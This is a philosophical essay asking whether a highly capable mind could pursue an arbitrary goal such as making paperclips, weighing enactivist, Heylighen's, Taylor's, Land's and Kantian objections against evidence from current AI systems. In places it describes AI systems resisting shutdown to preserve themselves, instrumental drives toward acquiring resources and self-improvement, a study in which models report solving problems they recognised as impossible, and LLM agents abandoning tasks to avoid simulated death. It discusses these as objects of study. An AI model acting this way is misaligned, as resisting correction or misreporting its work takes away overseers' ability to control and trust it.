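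Another objection is that a battery doesn't give the robot a real stake. Enactivists disagree about this. According to *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), strict enactivists tie autonomy to metabolism, while more permissive ones accept artificial forms of self-maintenance. Heylighen is closer to the strict view. He describes a robot's body as hard, inert material that needs only electricity and lacks anything like the hormones, cells and tissues that make an organism sensitive to any threat to its survival. But the example doesn't depend on the battery. We could replace the robot with a living creature, however fragile, that eats, sleeps and spends the rest of its time on paperclips. Human misers are mortal, living creatures with a similarly narrow goal, and some of them are very shrewd.

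The relevance argument excludes complete indifference to one's own continuation and wanting to stop existing immediately. Defenders of orthogonality can accept this with little change to their view. In the discussion below *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor mentions "die as fast as possible" as the kind of "especially stupid" goal that they already set aside. The argument doesn't exclude self-sacrifice, since people who value their lives sometimes give them up for a cause. It also doesn't exclude making paperclips, counting grains of sand or getting rid of humanity, as long as the agent also looks after itself.

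Hardly anyone fears a machine that wants to stop existing immediately. Many safety researchers would welcome a machine that was indifferent to its survival, because it would have less reason to resist being switched off. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, notes that people often use the word "corrigible" for AI that submits to shutdown or to changes in its values. A machine with concerns of its own might still submit, but it would need a reason that outweighed its interest in continuing to exist.

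### Do needs shape every later value?

An enactivist can reply that the robot example assumes what it is meant to show, because it places a ready-made goal alongside a need. In living things, needs come first and other values develop from them. On the enactivist view, as Rafiee and Sutton describe it, an agent perceives the world from the start in terms of what matters to its own survival. Heylighen describes how further values might develop, using the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of a "vicarious selector", an internal mechanism that rejects a bad action before it can kill the animal. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Later selectors build on earlier ones, so an animal that once pulled back from thorns in pain can learn to avoid the bush on sight. If all values develop this way, it may be impossible for a mind to have one as arbitrary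 as making paperclips.

The variety of human ends counts against this. People have much the same bodily needs, yet they have become monks, stamp collectors, mathematicians and arsonists. Some have starved themselves to death for a political cause, although few needs are more basic than food. Their needs may well have influenced all these lives, but nobody who knew only those needs could have predicted the ends or ruled out the strange ones. Heylighen himself says that conscious reflection lets people choose goals "that extend beyond the situation they perceive here and now". An enactivist might answer that human ends still fall within a recognisable range, and that a life devoted to paperclips lies outside it. But that range may reflect only the history of one species, whereas the relevance argument is supposed to cover every possible mind.

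Another problem with the reply is that an agent has its concern for itself in addition to its other goals, and this concern needn't make those goals any kinder. If the robot values survival for its own sake, it will resist people who try to switch it off even when a shutdown would lead to more paperclips. Heylighen himself thinks present AI systems have no wish to dominate anyone because they have no drive to maintain themselves, but he warns against letting AI agents replicate. Agents selected for their ability to grow and reproduce independently might start competing with people for electricity. So if capable machines had to be precarious, we would have more reason to worry about them.

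### Heylighen's case against single-goal agents

Some critics argue for tighter limits on a capable mind's goals. Heylighen, for example, argues that no agent can cope intelligently with an open-ended world if one fixed utility function determines everything it does. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the agent chooses whatever it expects to score highest. Heylighen thinks a capable agent must instead have many values, which apply in different circumstances and partly conflict.

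His main argument is that a single utility function would bring back the frame problem. An agent that judged each step by its effect on the final number of paperclips would have far too many consequences to search through. Broad intermediate aims would make this worse, because an agent that set out to eliminate every obstacle to paperclip production would have to consider an endless list of them, including hurricanes, rust, termites and nesting birds. Its plans would also interfere with one another. Replacing wood with metal keeps termites out but increases the risk of rust, and replacing the metal with concrete increases the risk of concrete rot.

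Heylighen thinks organisms avoid the problem because each of their selectors responds to something close at hand and nothing adds the results into a single score. People eat without restraint when they are hungry and remember that they want to lose weight when they are less hungry. He considers such inconsistency useful. For example, fear may have no influence on an animal's behaviour until a twig cracks, and then control it completely.

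This argument rests on a confusion between having a single final goal and using a single method to pursue it. An agent can't calculate how each step will affect the final total, but it can still pursue that total through habits, rules of thumb and rough estimates. A company that exists only to make money doesn't work out the effect of every email on its profits. Heylighen describes evolution in a similar way, with organisms carrying out one "guiding value of fitness" through an immense variety of selectors. A paperclip maker could likewise have thousands of selectors, each there because it tends to lead to more paperclips. It wouldn't have to eliminate every possible obstacle either, just as generals win wars without listing everything that could go wrong.

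Heylighen could answer that selectors don't reliably promote the goal they serve. For example, a liking for sweet things sometimes leads animals to eat poisonous fruit. An agent that relied on thousands of selectors might therefore end up with many values, whatever its makers intended. This seems plausible for systems that learn by trial and error, but it makes single-minded agents unlikely rather than impossible.

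This goal appears in warnings about AI more often than any other that constitutive objectors try to exclude. If Heylighen is right, the textbook paperclip maximiser could never be competent enough to be dangerous. But many people who worry about AI no longer expect anything so simple. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI that wants "200 different things, none of which are humanlike". It might care about an odd kind of symmetry, or about using computer memory elegantly because doing so once helped it with another task. They suppose that the AI combines these wants into a single score, which Heylighen would say it can't do. Their worry doesn't depend on the single score, because an AI that shifted between 200 alien values according to circumstances could be just as indifferent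 to people.

Carlsmith similarly describes the present worry as being about a "complex tangle" of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training. He takes it seriously but finds it less alarming than Yudkowsky and Soares do. He thinks a safe AI has to follow instructions and reject opportunities to go rogue, but needn't share our hopes for the distant future. An AI with rather alien motives might reliably behave this way, much as image-recognition systems work well enough without classifying pictures quite as people do. This reason for hope doesn't depend on how many values the AI has.

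Heylighen thinks that having many values offers some protection, because competing concerns hold each other back from extremes. An agent that cares about several things is indeed less likely to sacrifice everything to one of them, but this protects people only if at least one of its concerns is about people. An agent could have two hundred values about symmetry, memory and the like that conflict over almost everything and still all favour using the land that humans live on. Heylighen expects language models to pick up human values from the texts they learn from, but this claim is about one kind of system and gives no reason to think that every mind with many values must have ours.

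### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor argues that becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's values without leading all agents to the same ones. Taylor therefore rejects both the Diagonality Thesis and Yudkowsky's strong form of orthogonality, which holds that pursuing a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. In the geometrical metaphor behind these names, intelligence and goals are at right angles if they are independent and lie along a single diagonal if intelligence completely determines goals. Taylor guesses that the truth is about 3 degrees from the diagonal, while a reader of the essay suggested 60. Nobody knows how to measure such an angle, and Taylor is unsure what question the guess answers.

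The main argument is that limits on computation affect which preferences an agent has. In the standard theory, a perfectly rational agent has consistent preferences and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. No real agent can do the necessary calculations in a complicated environment, so simple agents tend to have inconsistent preferences. For example, someone might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. A trader could then charge them a penny for each swap around this circle until their money ran out, which philosophers call a money pump. More intelligent agents tend to notice such circles and remove them, so their preferences differ systematically from those of less intelligent agents, contrary to the strong form of orthogonality.

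Taylor also argues that we can't neatly separate an agent's values from its beliefs. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ P(w) × U(a, w),

where P(w) is the probability the agent gives to the world being in state w, U(a, w) is the value it places on the result of doing a in that state, and Σ means adding up over all the states. Suppose we double P for every state in which it rains and halve U for everything that happens in those states. Each product stays the same, so the agent ranks its options exactly as before. (Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 doesn't affect the ranking.) The agent's choices alone can't tell us whether it expects more rain or cares more about what happens when it rains. Since intelligence clearly affects beliefs, Taylor infers that it probably affects values too, though Taylor considers this a weaker argument than the one about computation.

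Taylor's preferred model of reasoning with limited resources is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a betting market among computer programs, with a theorem prover to settle the bets. Over time the probabilities become more consistent with one another. For statements that can never be proved or disproved, different versions of the algorithm can settle on different probabilities, but these also change before they settle. Taylor can't divide the system into a part that reflection doesn't change and a part that it always brings to the same answer, and suspects that advanced agents don't divide that way either.

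*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* and Taylor both point out that an agent has to translate its goals into each new theory of physics it accepts. Taylor knows of no satisfactory method for doing this.

The best objection to these arguments is that they restrict the form of an agent's preferences much more than their content. A paperclip maximiser consistently prefers more paperclips to fewer, so a trader could not exploit it through a circular series of trades. The trade-off between beliefs and values only lets us describe the same agent differently, without changing the choices that people fear. One reader objected that an arbitrarily intelligent agent could still, in principle, come to have any coherent utility function over a theory that closely matches reality. Taylor grants in the same discussion that agents like paperclip maximisers seem possible. Obliqueness therefore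 counts against the strong form of the thesis and against the claim that intelligence carries no information about goals, but it does little to weaken Bostrom's claim about possibility.

The problem of translating goals is most serious for a paperclip maximiser, because an advanced physics may have no natural place for paperclips. The same may be true of friendship. Taylor accepts this and thinks it impossible to align a superintelligence with existing human values. If so, the argument also rules out the goal that most people would want such a machine to pursue.

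### Land on intelligence as its own end

The philosopher Nick Land defends a far stronger restriction, based on the drives that instrumental convergence predicts. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro's list of these drives includes efficiency, creativity, self-preservation and acquiring resources. Most writers treat them as means to other goals, but Land claims in a 2013 blog post that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes" (the blogger Malcolm Pollack quotes the post at length in *Of Machines and Monkeys*). Land regards the growth of intelligence as the greatest of these drives. He thinks a truly capable mind would want to become more intelligent for its own sake and would abandon any goal that got in the way.

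Land argues that nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating something that was useful as a means, and Pollack finds this plausible. Loyalty, for instance, may have spread because it helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but people now value it for its own sake, even when it does nothing for their genes. Land's premise therefore suggests that means can turn into genuine ends, and some of these, such as loyalty to a friend, are not on Omohundro's list. Engineers might also give a machine an end that nature would never have produced.

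Pollack himself objects to Land's confidence that nobody will find purposes outside nature. He thinks that only God could provide such purposes, and that Land can't know there are none. Pollack adds that if there are none, he is free to choose whatever goals he likes. This is much closer to the orthogonality thesis than to Land's view.

Land also argues that a mind that improves itself without limit will outcompete one held back by another goal, so only self-improving minds will last. The best objection is that a mind can improve itself just as well when it values improvement only as a means. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point about curiosity. People investigate things because they enjoy learning, but an AI could estimate how useful a piece of information is likely to be and act on that. It could learn from experience to investigate every strange squawk from the bathroom, but to check a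 discoloured patch of ground only when that took little effort. It might even learn more efficiently than an AI that loved knowledge, since it wouldn't waste time on useless puzzles. They compare this with chess, where a player protects pawns in order to win and would probably play worse if sentimentally attached to them.

Their example of a mind with a single goal wants to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It would expand its intelligence as long as doing so led to more cubes. If it came to value intelligence for its own sake, it would spend some resources on thinking that produced no cubes. It can foresee this, so it has a reason not to adopt that value.

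In Land's most distinctive argument, someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him vastly more intelligent but may change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. Land says that refusing the pill means trusting something else more than intelligence as a guide to what to do. Gandhi could defend his refusal only by thinking, and would then be relying on what he refused to put first. But relying on thought to reach a decision doesn't make thought one's final goal. Gandhi could also think the offer through, decide that the risk to his values was too great, and look for a safer way to become more intelligent. A paperclip maximiser could do the same, measuring the risk in paperclips.

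If Land were right, no highly capable mind would devote itself to either paperclips or human welfare. Such minds would instead protect themselves, gather resources and increase their own intelligence for no further purpose. People who warn about AI fear this behaviour whether it is a means or an end. Land welcomes the prospect and calls specifically human priorities "monkey business".

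## Do present AI systems show that competence needs no concerns?

According to the relevance argument, only precarious, self-maintaining things can select what matters, so a system with nothing at stake should fail at open-ended tasks. Language models are a good test of this prediction because enactivists say they have nothing at stake. Heylighen observes that a language model is active only while it processes an input, so between inputs there is nothing to disturb. Jaeger and colleagues count every algorithm as non-living. If language models succeed at open-ended tasks anyway, the argument has a false premise.

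### What systems with nothing at stake can do

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a measure called the 50% time horizon, which is how long people with relevant expertise need for tasks that a given system completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure by timing people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software. In March 2025 the best systems had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A task of that length would take a programmer more than three working days, and she would repeatedly have to decide which files to read and which error messages to ignore.

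ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time hardly changed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which makes the early progress look more impressive than it was but doesn't affect the recent progress. Even the low estimate of 12 hours is a long task for a system said to be unable to tell what matters.

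A more famous example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which was open from 1859 until a proof made with AI settled it in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a version of the more general hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. At any point in a proof, one could write down endlessly many true statements, nearly all of them useless.

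Yet the same systems sometimes fail at things most people find easy. Kelly and colleagues built an exam of 544 questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants.

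Much of this drop is simple arithmetic. A system that is right 97% of the time, and whose errors fall at random, will get four answers in a row right with probability

0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89.

The researchers also designed the exam to target weak spots, building each family from a question that at least one of five models had answered wrong at least once in four tries.

Visual perception accounts for 73% of the errors, whereas the relevance argument predicts that an agent with no sense of relevance should get lost among irrelevant facts. The question about the mugs already specifies steam as the relevant feature, so a model that answers wrongly has probably misread the picture. Consistency ranged from 19% to 92% among twelve representative models. None of the twelve has anything at stake, so something else must explain why some are so much more reliable than others.

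### How a network selects what matters

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Suppose the text so far is "Smoke poured from the toaster, so the guest reached for the". The model has to work out which earlier words bear on the next one, and it does this with a mechanism called attention. It calculates a score s for each earlier word and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

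wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ).

If "toaster" scores 3, "smoke" scores 2 and "guest" scores 0, and we ignore the other words, their weights are about 70%, 26% and 4%. The model combines information from the words in these proportions, so "toaster" and "smoke" have most of the influence on its prediction. A real model repeats this in many layers and works with fragments of words as well as whole words.

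Nobody sets the scores by hand. In training, the model gives a probability p to the word that actually came next in some human text, and the training program calculates an error, called the loss:

loss = −ln p.

If the next word was "plug" and the model gave it a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3. At a probability of 0.8, the loss would be 0.22. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Attending to the wrong words tends to make predictions worse, so over billions of examples the model comes to give high scores to the words that improve its predictions.

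Standard attention gives a score to every earlier word, relevant or not, so it may sound like Dennett's robot, which was still listing irrelevant facts when the bomb went off. But the robot was deducing the consequences of its actions, and those multiply at every step. With 100,000 words of text, each attention unit needs only 100,000 scores to predict the next word, which is easy for a modern chip. An agent can apparently glance at everything in front of it, provided that it doesn't reason about everything.

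A high loss does a model no harm, though an enactivist might say that the loss is the model's stake. A badly trained network runs just as smoothly as a good one, and it has no equivalent of the limits beyond which a cell dies. Its weights also normally stay fixed after training, so its mistakes no longer change it. Heylighen does compare reinforcement learning to evolution, because successful responses become more likely to recur and unsuccessful ones fade away. The model resembles a bacterium in having a history of selection that determined what it responds to, but it can't starve as a bacterium can.

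If we call the loss a stake anyway, the premise that selection requires a stake is true of language models, but it no longer counts against the orthogonality thesis. Engineers can define a loss for almost any outcome they can measure, including the number of paperclips in a warehouse. If having a loss is enough for having concerns, a system can have concerns about almost anything.

### Do the systems only imitate?

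Jaeger and colleagues would not accept these successes as counterexamples. They think an algorithm can only mimic intelligence, and can solve only problems that the rules of its small world already encode, "explicitly or implicitly". The word "implicitly" makes this hard to test. If we treat every problem a program solves as implicitly encoded, no success could count against the claim.

A more testable version is that machines without needs will do well only where somebody has already defined the problem. Some of the evidence supports this. A mathematical conjecture is about as well defined as a problem can be, since the statement is precise, the rules of proof are fixed and a computer can check the result. METR's figure of 27 hours also comes from tasks with checkable answers. Neither result shows that a machine can work out for itself what the problem is.

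Models have done worse on tasks that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Heylighen cites early evidence that AI agents do worse than humans on open-ended research questions, even with plenty of computing power.

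Real work seems to be harder than benchmarks too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the time horizon based on benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. When the required success rate is 80% instead of 50%, the estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. A gap this large is a good reason not to treat the 27 hours as a measure of what these systems can do in an office.

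A more ordinary explanation is that developers improve models by rewarding success, which is easy when a program can check the answer. It is much harder when the goal is vague, or when nobody will know for a year whether a new direction of research was worth taking. If this is the reason, the gap in performance between the two kinds of task should narrow as developers find better ways to give feedback, even if the models remain as invulnerable as they are now. If Jaeger and colleagues are right, better feedback should make little difference, because the models would still lack goals of their own.

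So far the gap has narrowed slightly. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". This is weak evidence for the feedback explanation, because it covers one kind of task over one year, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

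Jaeger and colleagues could still argue that a machine that designed excellent evaluations would only be imitating a researcher. They may be right, but a good enough imitation of planning produces the same plans as real planning.

### Do they borrow relevance from people?

Heylighen accepts that language models are competent, and he attributes their competence to the concerns of the people who wrote the training texts, which influenced what they wrote. A recipe, for example, gives the temperature of the oven but not the colour of its door. A model that learns to predict recipes therefore learns which facts about ovens matter to cooks, without needing food itself. Heylighen argues that language models avoid the frame problem in this way, because they generate continuations that human experience has made plausible without evaluating the rest.

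This is a good explanation of much of what language models can do. But anyone who accepts it has given up the claim that a competent system needs concerns of its own, and can claim only that the system must learn from somebody who had concerns. The makers of a paperclip maximiser could easily meet that condition by training it on human writing.

Heylighen's account does predict that models should struggle where human texts give no guidance, since it holds that their sense of relevance comes from those texts. He expects diminishing returns now that models have absorbed most of what people have written down, and thinks extra computing power will mainly help with well-structured problems, such as proving theorems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is consistent with this, but it also shows that a sense of relevance taken from human texts can lead to results those texts don't contain, since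 the mathematical literature had a great deal about which approaches looked promising but no proof.

Models also no longer learn only from text. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Such a model learns what matters in a piece of code partly from whether the code works. People chose the task and wrote the check, but didn't have to show the model which lines to look at. As a system learns more from such checks, borrowing can explain less of its competence.

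Heylighen also thinks that a model can't learn what humans find relevant without also learning human values. He says that a language model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible would never suggest using human flesh as raw material, even if a new technique made this possible. In his view, nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step, so the model wouldn't treat it as relevant to the task.

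But he also says that developers have to train models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. This training would be unnecessary if a model that had absorbed human values from text couldn't pick out what is relevant to making bombs. Human texts show what matters for many purposes, including ones their writers condemn. A detective novelist may disapprove of poisoning and still describe arsenic accurately. So a system can learn from people what is relevant to a goal without learning their opinion of it. Which values language models pick up is an empirical question, and their need to judge relevance doesn't settle it.

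### Do they understand what they are doing?

Other critics accept that the systems are competent but deny that they understand anything. *The Problem of Meaning* distinguishes meaning from information. A system carries information about the world if its states correlate with the world's, as a thermometer's reading does with the temperature. According to the paper, those states mean something to the system only if it has needs and concerns, and a history of acting on them.

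This may well be true of meaning, but it doesn't predict that a system without meaning will fail at anything. A paperclip maximiser that understood nothing but planned superbly would still combine high intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, with an arbitrary goal. In 2022, *The Problem of Meaning* did connect its view to an observable difficulty, reporting that engineers had found it hard to build systems that are sensitive to what is relevant in a changing context. It proposed that they build agents with needs. Engineers have since made a great deal of progress on that sensitivity without doing so. A critic who now says that the systems are competent but lack understanding is defending a different claim.

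Someone who wants to keep an observable claim could say that a system without understanding will carry on when anyone who understood the task would stop. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes something like this. It compares solvable problems with closely matched impossible ones and finds that a model can notice that a problem is impossible and still report that it has solved it. This fits Haugeland's complaint that computers don't give a damn. Newer models in the study were not consistently more accurate than older ones, so it isn't obvious that this fault will go away by itself.

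Still, a model that does this has identified the most important fact. It fails by not acting on that fact, which isn't the failure the relevance argument predicts. People with a great deal to lose also sign off work they know to be faulty. Here too, systems with equally little at stake differed a lot. On one group of 25 solvable problems, GPT-6 Astra solved every problem in every run, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 in all three of its runs.

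### Machines with something to lose

These results suggest that a machine can do a great deal without needs. In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed that a machine might do better with them. Homeostasis keeps a body's internal state within the limits that allow it to live. They wanted engineers to build robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that the robots could detect damage to themselves and would have to avoid it. They expected such machines to have something equivalent to feelings and to function better across a range of environments.

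Man, Damasio and the computer scientist Hartmut Neven tested a simple version of the idea in *Need is All You Need* (2022). They trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, and made each network vulnerable to the objects it recognised. Recognising some objects excited the network's artificial neurons and recognising others inhibited them, which changed how fast the network learned. The researchers then kept changing which label went with which kind of picture, so the network had to replace old associations with new ones. The vulnerable networks adapted better than networks without this feature, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

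This is the best evidence that vulnerability can help a machine. But the tasks were small, and networks without needs also learned them, though less well when the labels kept changing. It is also unclear how much vulnerability itself helped, because the network could speed up its learning when its surroundings changed. Engineers can give a network this ability directly, for example by raising its learning rate whenever its errors increase, without making anything good or bad for the network.

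Homeostatic reinforcement learning builds a need into the reward. In the version that Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin published in 2014, an agent has a drive D, which measures how far its internal state is from the ideal. Its reward for an action is the amount by which the action reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after).

Suppose an agent's ideal energy level is 10, D is the distance from 10, and a meal adds 5. If the agent eats a meal at level 4, it moves to 9, so D falls from 6 to 1 and the reward is 5. A second meal moves it from 9 to 14, so D rises from 1 to 4 and the reward is −3. Food matters to this agent when it is hungry and puts it off when it is full. Enactivists admire this kind of sensitivity to circumstances in living things, and here it follows from a short formula.

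The formula also shows that needs play little special role in learning. An agent learns from r as it would from any other reward, and the mathematics doesn't require the internal state to be energy. If we replaced energy with the number of paperclips in a tray, with an ideal level of a million, the agent would learn in exactly the same way. Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that pursues this kind of reward also keeps its body stable, which is a useful result about animals, but they didn't set out to show that agents with other rewards are less capable.

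*The Problem of Meaning* discusses a related approach based on the free energy principle, which is roughly the idea that organisms act to stay in the states they expect to be in. In a 2020 simulation by Tschantz and colleagues, an artificial bacterium learned to swim towards food by choosing actions on this basis. But the same mathematics can describe two swinging pendulums, and nobody thinks pendulums have concerns. *The Problem of Meaning* therefore adds the condition that the agent must actively change its relation to its surroundings. The simulated bacterium meets this condition, but a program with an ordinary reward for reaching food could have done everything it did.

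*Having Multiple Selves Helps Learning Agents Explore and Adapt in Complex Changing Worlds* (2023), by Zack Dulberg and colleagues, is relevant to Heylighen's view that an agent needs many separate values. Simulated agents had to find different resources to keep several bodily variables near their ideal levels. Some agents combined all their needs into a single measure of success. Others had a separate module for each need, and the modules together determined what the agent did. The modular agents explored more without being instructed to, coped better when the environment changed, and managed better as the number of needs increased. This supports Heylighen's view that many selectors work better than a single score. It doesn't show that having needs made the agents more capable, because both kinds of agent had the same needs.

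To test the relevance argument properly, researchers would have to train two systems that differ only in whether they have something to lose, then compare them on tasks that call for judgement, such as designing evaluations. If the argument is right, the vulnerable system should do much better. None of these experiments comes close to such a test, because their tasks involve recognising pictures or finding food in simple simulated worlds.

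One experiment with language models suggests that vulnerability can also interfere with carrying out a task. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami (2025) put language models in charge of simulated creatures that use up energy and die when it runs out. When the creatures were told to fetch treasure from the other side of a lethal poison zone, many abandoned the task to avoid dying, and compliance fell from 100% to 33%. The models themselves were never in danger, so the experiment tests at most how they behave when they control a simulated creature that can die. But an agent that really could die would have the same reason to abandon the task.

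## Why do Kantians think that reason itself condemns some ends?

Kantians can accept that a machine with nothing at stake might plan very well. They object that the paperclip maximiser couldn't justify its goal if it questioned its own choices, as a rational being can. This idea comes from Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, who held that morality is a requirement of reason and applies to every rational being, whatever it wants.

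### Two kinds of "ought"

A doctor who tells a patient "you ought to exercise" usually means that exercise will keep the patient healthy. Kant called this a hypothetical imperative, because it applies only to people who have adopted a certain end, in this case health. A categorical imperative applies to people whatever their ends are. For example, "you ought to make only promises you intend to keep" applies even to a swindler who has no intention of being honest.

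Christine Korsgaard, a leading defender of Kant's ethics, argues in *How We Can Be Free* (2024) that means-ends reasoning involves an unconditional requirement, though it seems to involve only hypothetical ones. Advice to exercise depends on an end, but the principle behind it, that whoever wills an end must take the means to it, holds for all rational beings whatever their ends. She derives this principle from what willing is. To will an end is to set yourself to bring it about, not just to want it, and you can do that only by using means. So anyone who accepts the principle can't reject the moral requirement merely because it is unconditional.

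That is a fair reply to people who find unconditional requirements mysterious in general. But a machine must follow the principle about means to get anything done, while it might get a great deal done without following morality. In a footnote that Korsgaard quotes, Kant himself supposes that "the most rational being of this world" might work out how to satisfy as many of its inclinations as possible without even suspecting that there is a moral law. He adds that if the law didn't come from within us, no amount of subtle reasoning would produce it. This is very close to the thesis Bostrom proposed two centuries later. Korsgaard thinks Kant was wrong here, and that the moral law follows from what it is to choose.

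### From making a choice to valuing oneself

The best-known version of Korsgaard's argument is in her lectures *The Sources of Normativity* (1992). A nurse who is due at the hospital may wake up wanting to stay in bed. Unlike an animal, which simply sleeps when it wants to, she can notice this desire and ask whether it is a good reason to stay in bed. Once she has asked, the desire alone can't settle the question, and she has to endorse or reject it.

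To do that, she needs a principle about what counts as a reason. Nobody else can supply it, because she could step back from any instruction and ask why she should follow it. Her will must therefore give itself a law. So far, the only requirement on this law is that it be a law. Korsgaard takes this to be what Kant's categorical imperative requires, namely that one act only on a maxim one could will to be a law. A maxim is the principle of an action, and includes both what the agent will do and for what end.

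Kant thought that this was already the moral law, but Korsgaard distinguishes the two. The moral law also requires that every rational being could accept the maxim as part of a shared scheme of cooperation. The argument so far doesn't establish this, because it leaves open whom the law must cover. Someone who treats every passing desire as a reason has a law of a sort, and an egoist has one that covers the interests of her whole life, but neither is the moral law, because neither covers all rational beings.

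The paperclip maximiser's law, "do whatever yields the most paperclips", is as general as the egoist's. Good planning probably requires more than following each passing desire, since an agent that did only that would abandon every plan soon after starting it. But the argument so far doesn't show that anything is wrong with the maximiser.

Korsgaard next introduces the idea of a practical identity, "a description under which you value yourself". The nurse gets up because she is a nurse, and lying in bed while her patients wait would betray that identity. She may also be a mother, a Catholic and somebody's friend, and each of these identities gives her reasons. She could give up any of them, but she would still need some identity, because without one she would have no reasons, and a reflective being can't act without reasons. Korsgaard infers that if the nurse takes any of her identities seriously,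 she must also value what makes her need them, which is her nature as a being that chooses for reasons. Kant called this nature "humanity". He meant the capacity to set ends by rational choice, not membership of a species, so a machine with that capacity would have humanity too.

Korsgaard (2021) reports in *Valuing Our Humanity* that many readers couldn't see why the condition of all value must itself be valuable. Oxygen, for example, is a condition of every fire but isn't itself on fire. She now thinks she doesn't need the general principle, because to value a person is to treat what they choose or care about as worth pursuing. You already treat your own interests this way just because they are yours, so you value yourself.

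This reply works better for people than for the paperclip maximiser. Someone choosing a holiday counts her love of the sea as a reason to go to the coast. The machine doesn't make paperclips for its own sake or because it would enjoy having them. It would scrap itself to make room for a more productive successor, and it treats its ability to choose as just another tool for making paperclips. If someone asked why paperclips matter, it could answer that they just do. Korsgaard would say that this answer gives paperclips a value independent of anyone's valuing them, which she thinks nobody is entitled to claim. But many moral philosophers believe in values of that kind, and if they are mistaken, the mistake doesn't stop them from running their lives well.

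The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni has a more general objection, which Erkan (2025) discusses in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*. Sangiovanni thinks Korsgaard assumes what she needs to prove, that rationality is valuable. Even if choosing commits us to treating our rational nature as good, it doesn't follow that our rational nature is good.

### From oneself to everyone

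Suppose the nurse must value her own humanity. Philosophers most often dispute the next step, which is that she must value everyone else's too.

A common argument is that if my humanity gives me reasons, consistency requires that yours must give me reasons too. Korsgaard agrees with critics that consistency only requires me to admit that your humanity gives *you* reasons, not to share them. Two bidders at an auction can each see that the other has a reason to win without that giving either of them a reason to stop bidding.

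She argues instead that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein held that there could be no language that only one person could possibly understand, because that person could never be wrong about how to use a word, and a word that nobody can misuse has no meaning. Korsgaard thinks reasons are similar. A reason lays down what someone should do, and if I can bind myself by it, I must be able to bind you by it in the same way.

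She supports this with everyday examples. If I call your name and you keep walking, you are now ignoring me. When a student asks to see a teacher and they settle on three o'clock tomorrow, they make one decision together rather than each deciding privately and announcing the result. And if you are tormenting a stranger who asks how you would like it, you realise that in his place you would think your tormentor had a reason to stop. You would think so simply because you are someone, which is also true of him.

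Korsgaard expects the egoist to reply that this only shows how susceptible human beings are to pressure from one another. She answers that you could escape the argument only by hearing the stranger's words as mere noise, which is impossible if you know the language. But a general who intercepts an enemy's orders understands every word and has no reason to obey them. A paperclip maximiser could hear "please stop" in the same way, as useful evidence about what the speaker will do next. Korsgaard may be right about how people who already recognise each other reason together, but she hasn't shown that anything able to understand a request must count it as a reason.

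If the step succeeded, it would lead to Kant's formula of humanity, the principle that we must always treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, as an end and never merely as a means.

### A machine's maxim

Suppose the paperclip maximiser wants wire on credit and doesn't intend to pay for it. Its maxim is "promise falsely whenever it yields more paperclips". To apply the universal-law test, we imagine that everyone acts on this maxim and ask whether the machine could still get what it wants by acting on it. In that world, suppliers know that buyers promise to pay whenever a false promise suits them, so nobody delivers wire on credit and the machine's promise gets it nothing. Its plan works only if other people are more honest than it is, so it can't will both the plan and a law that everyone follow it.

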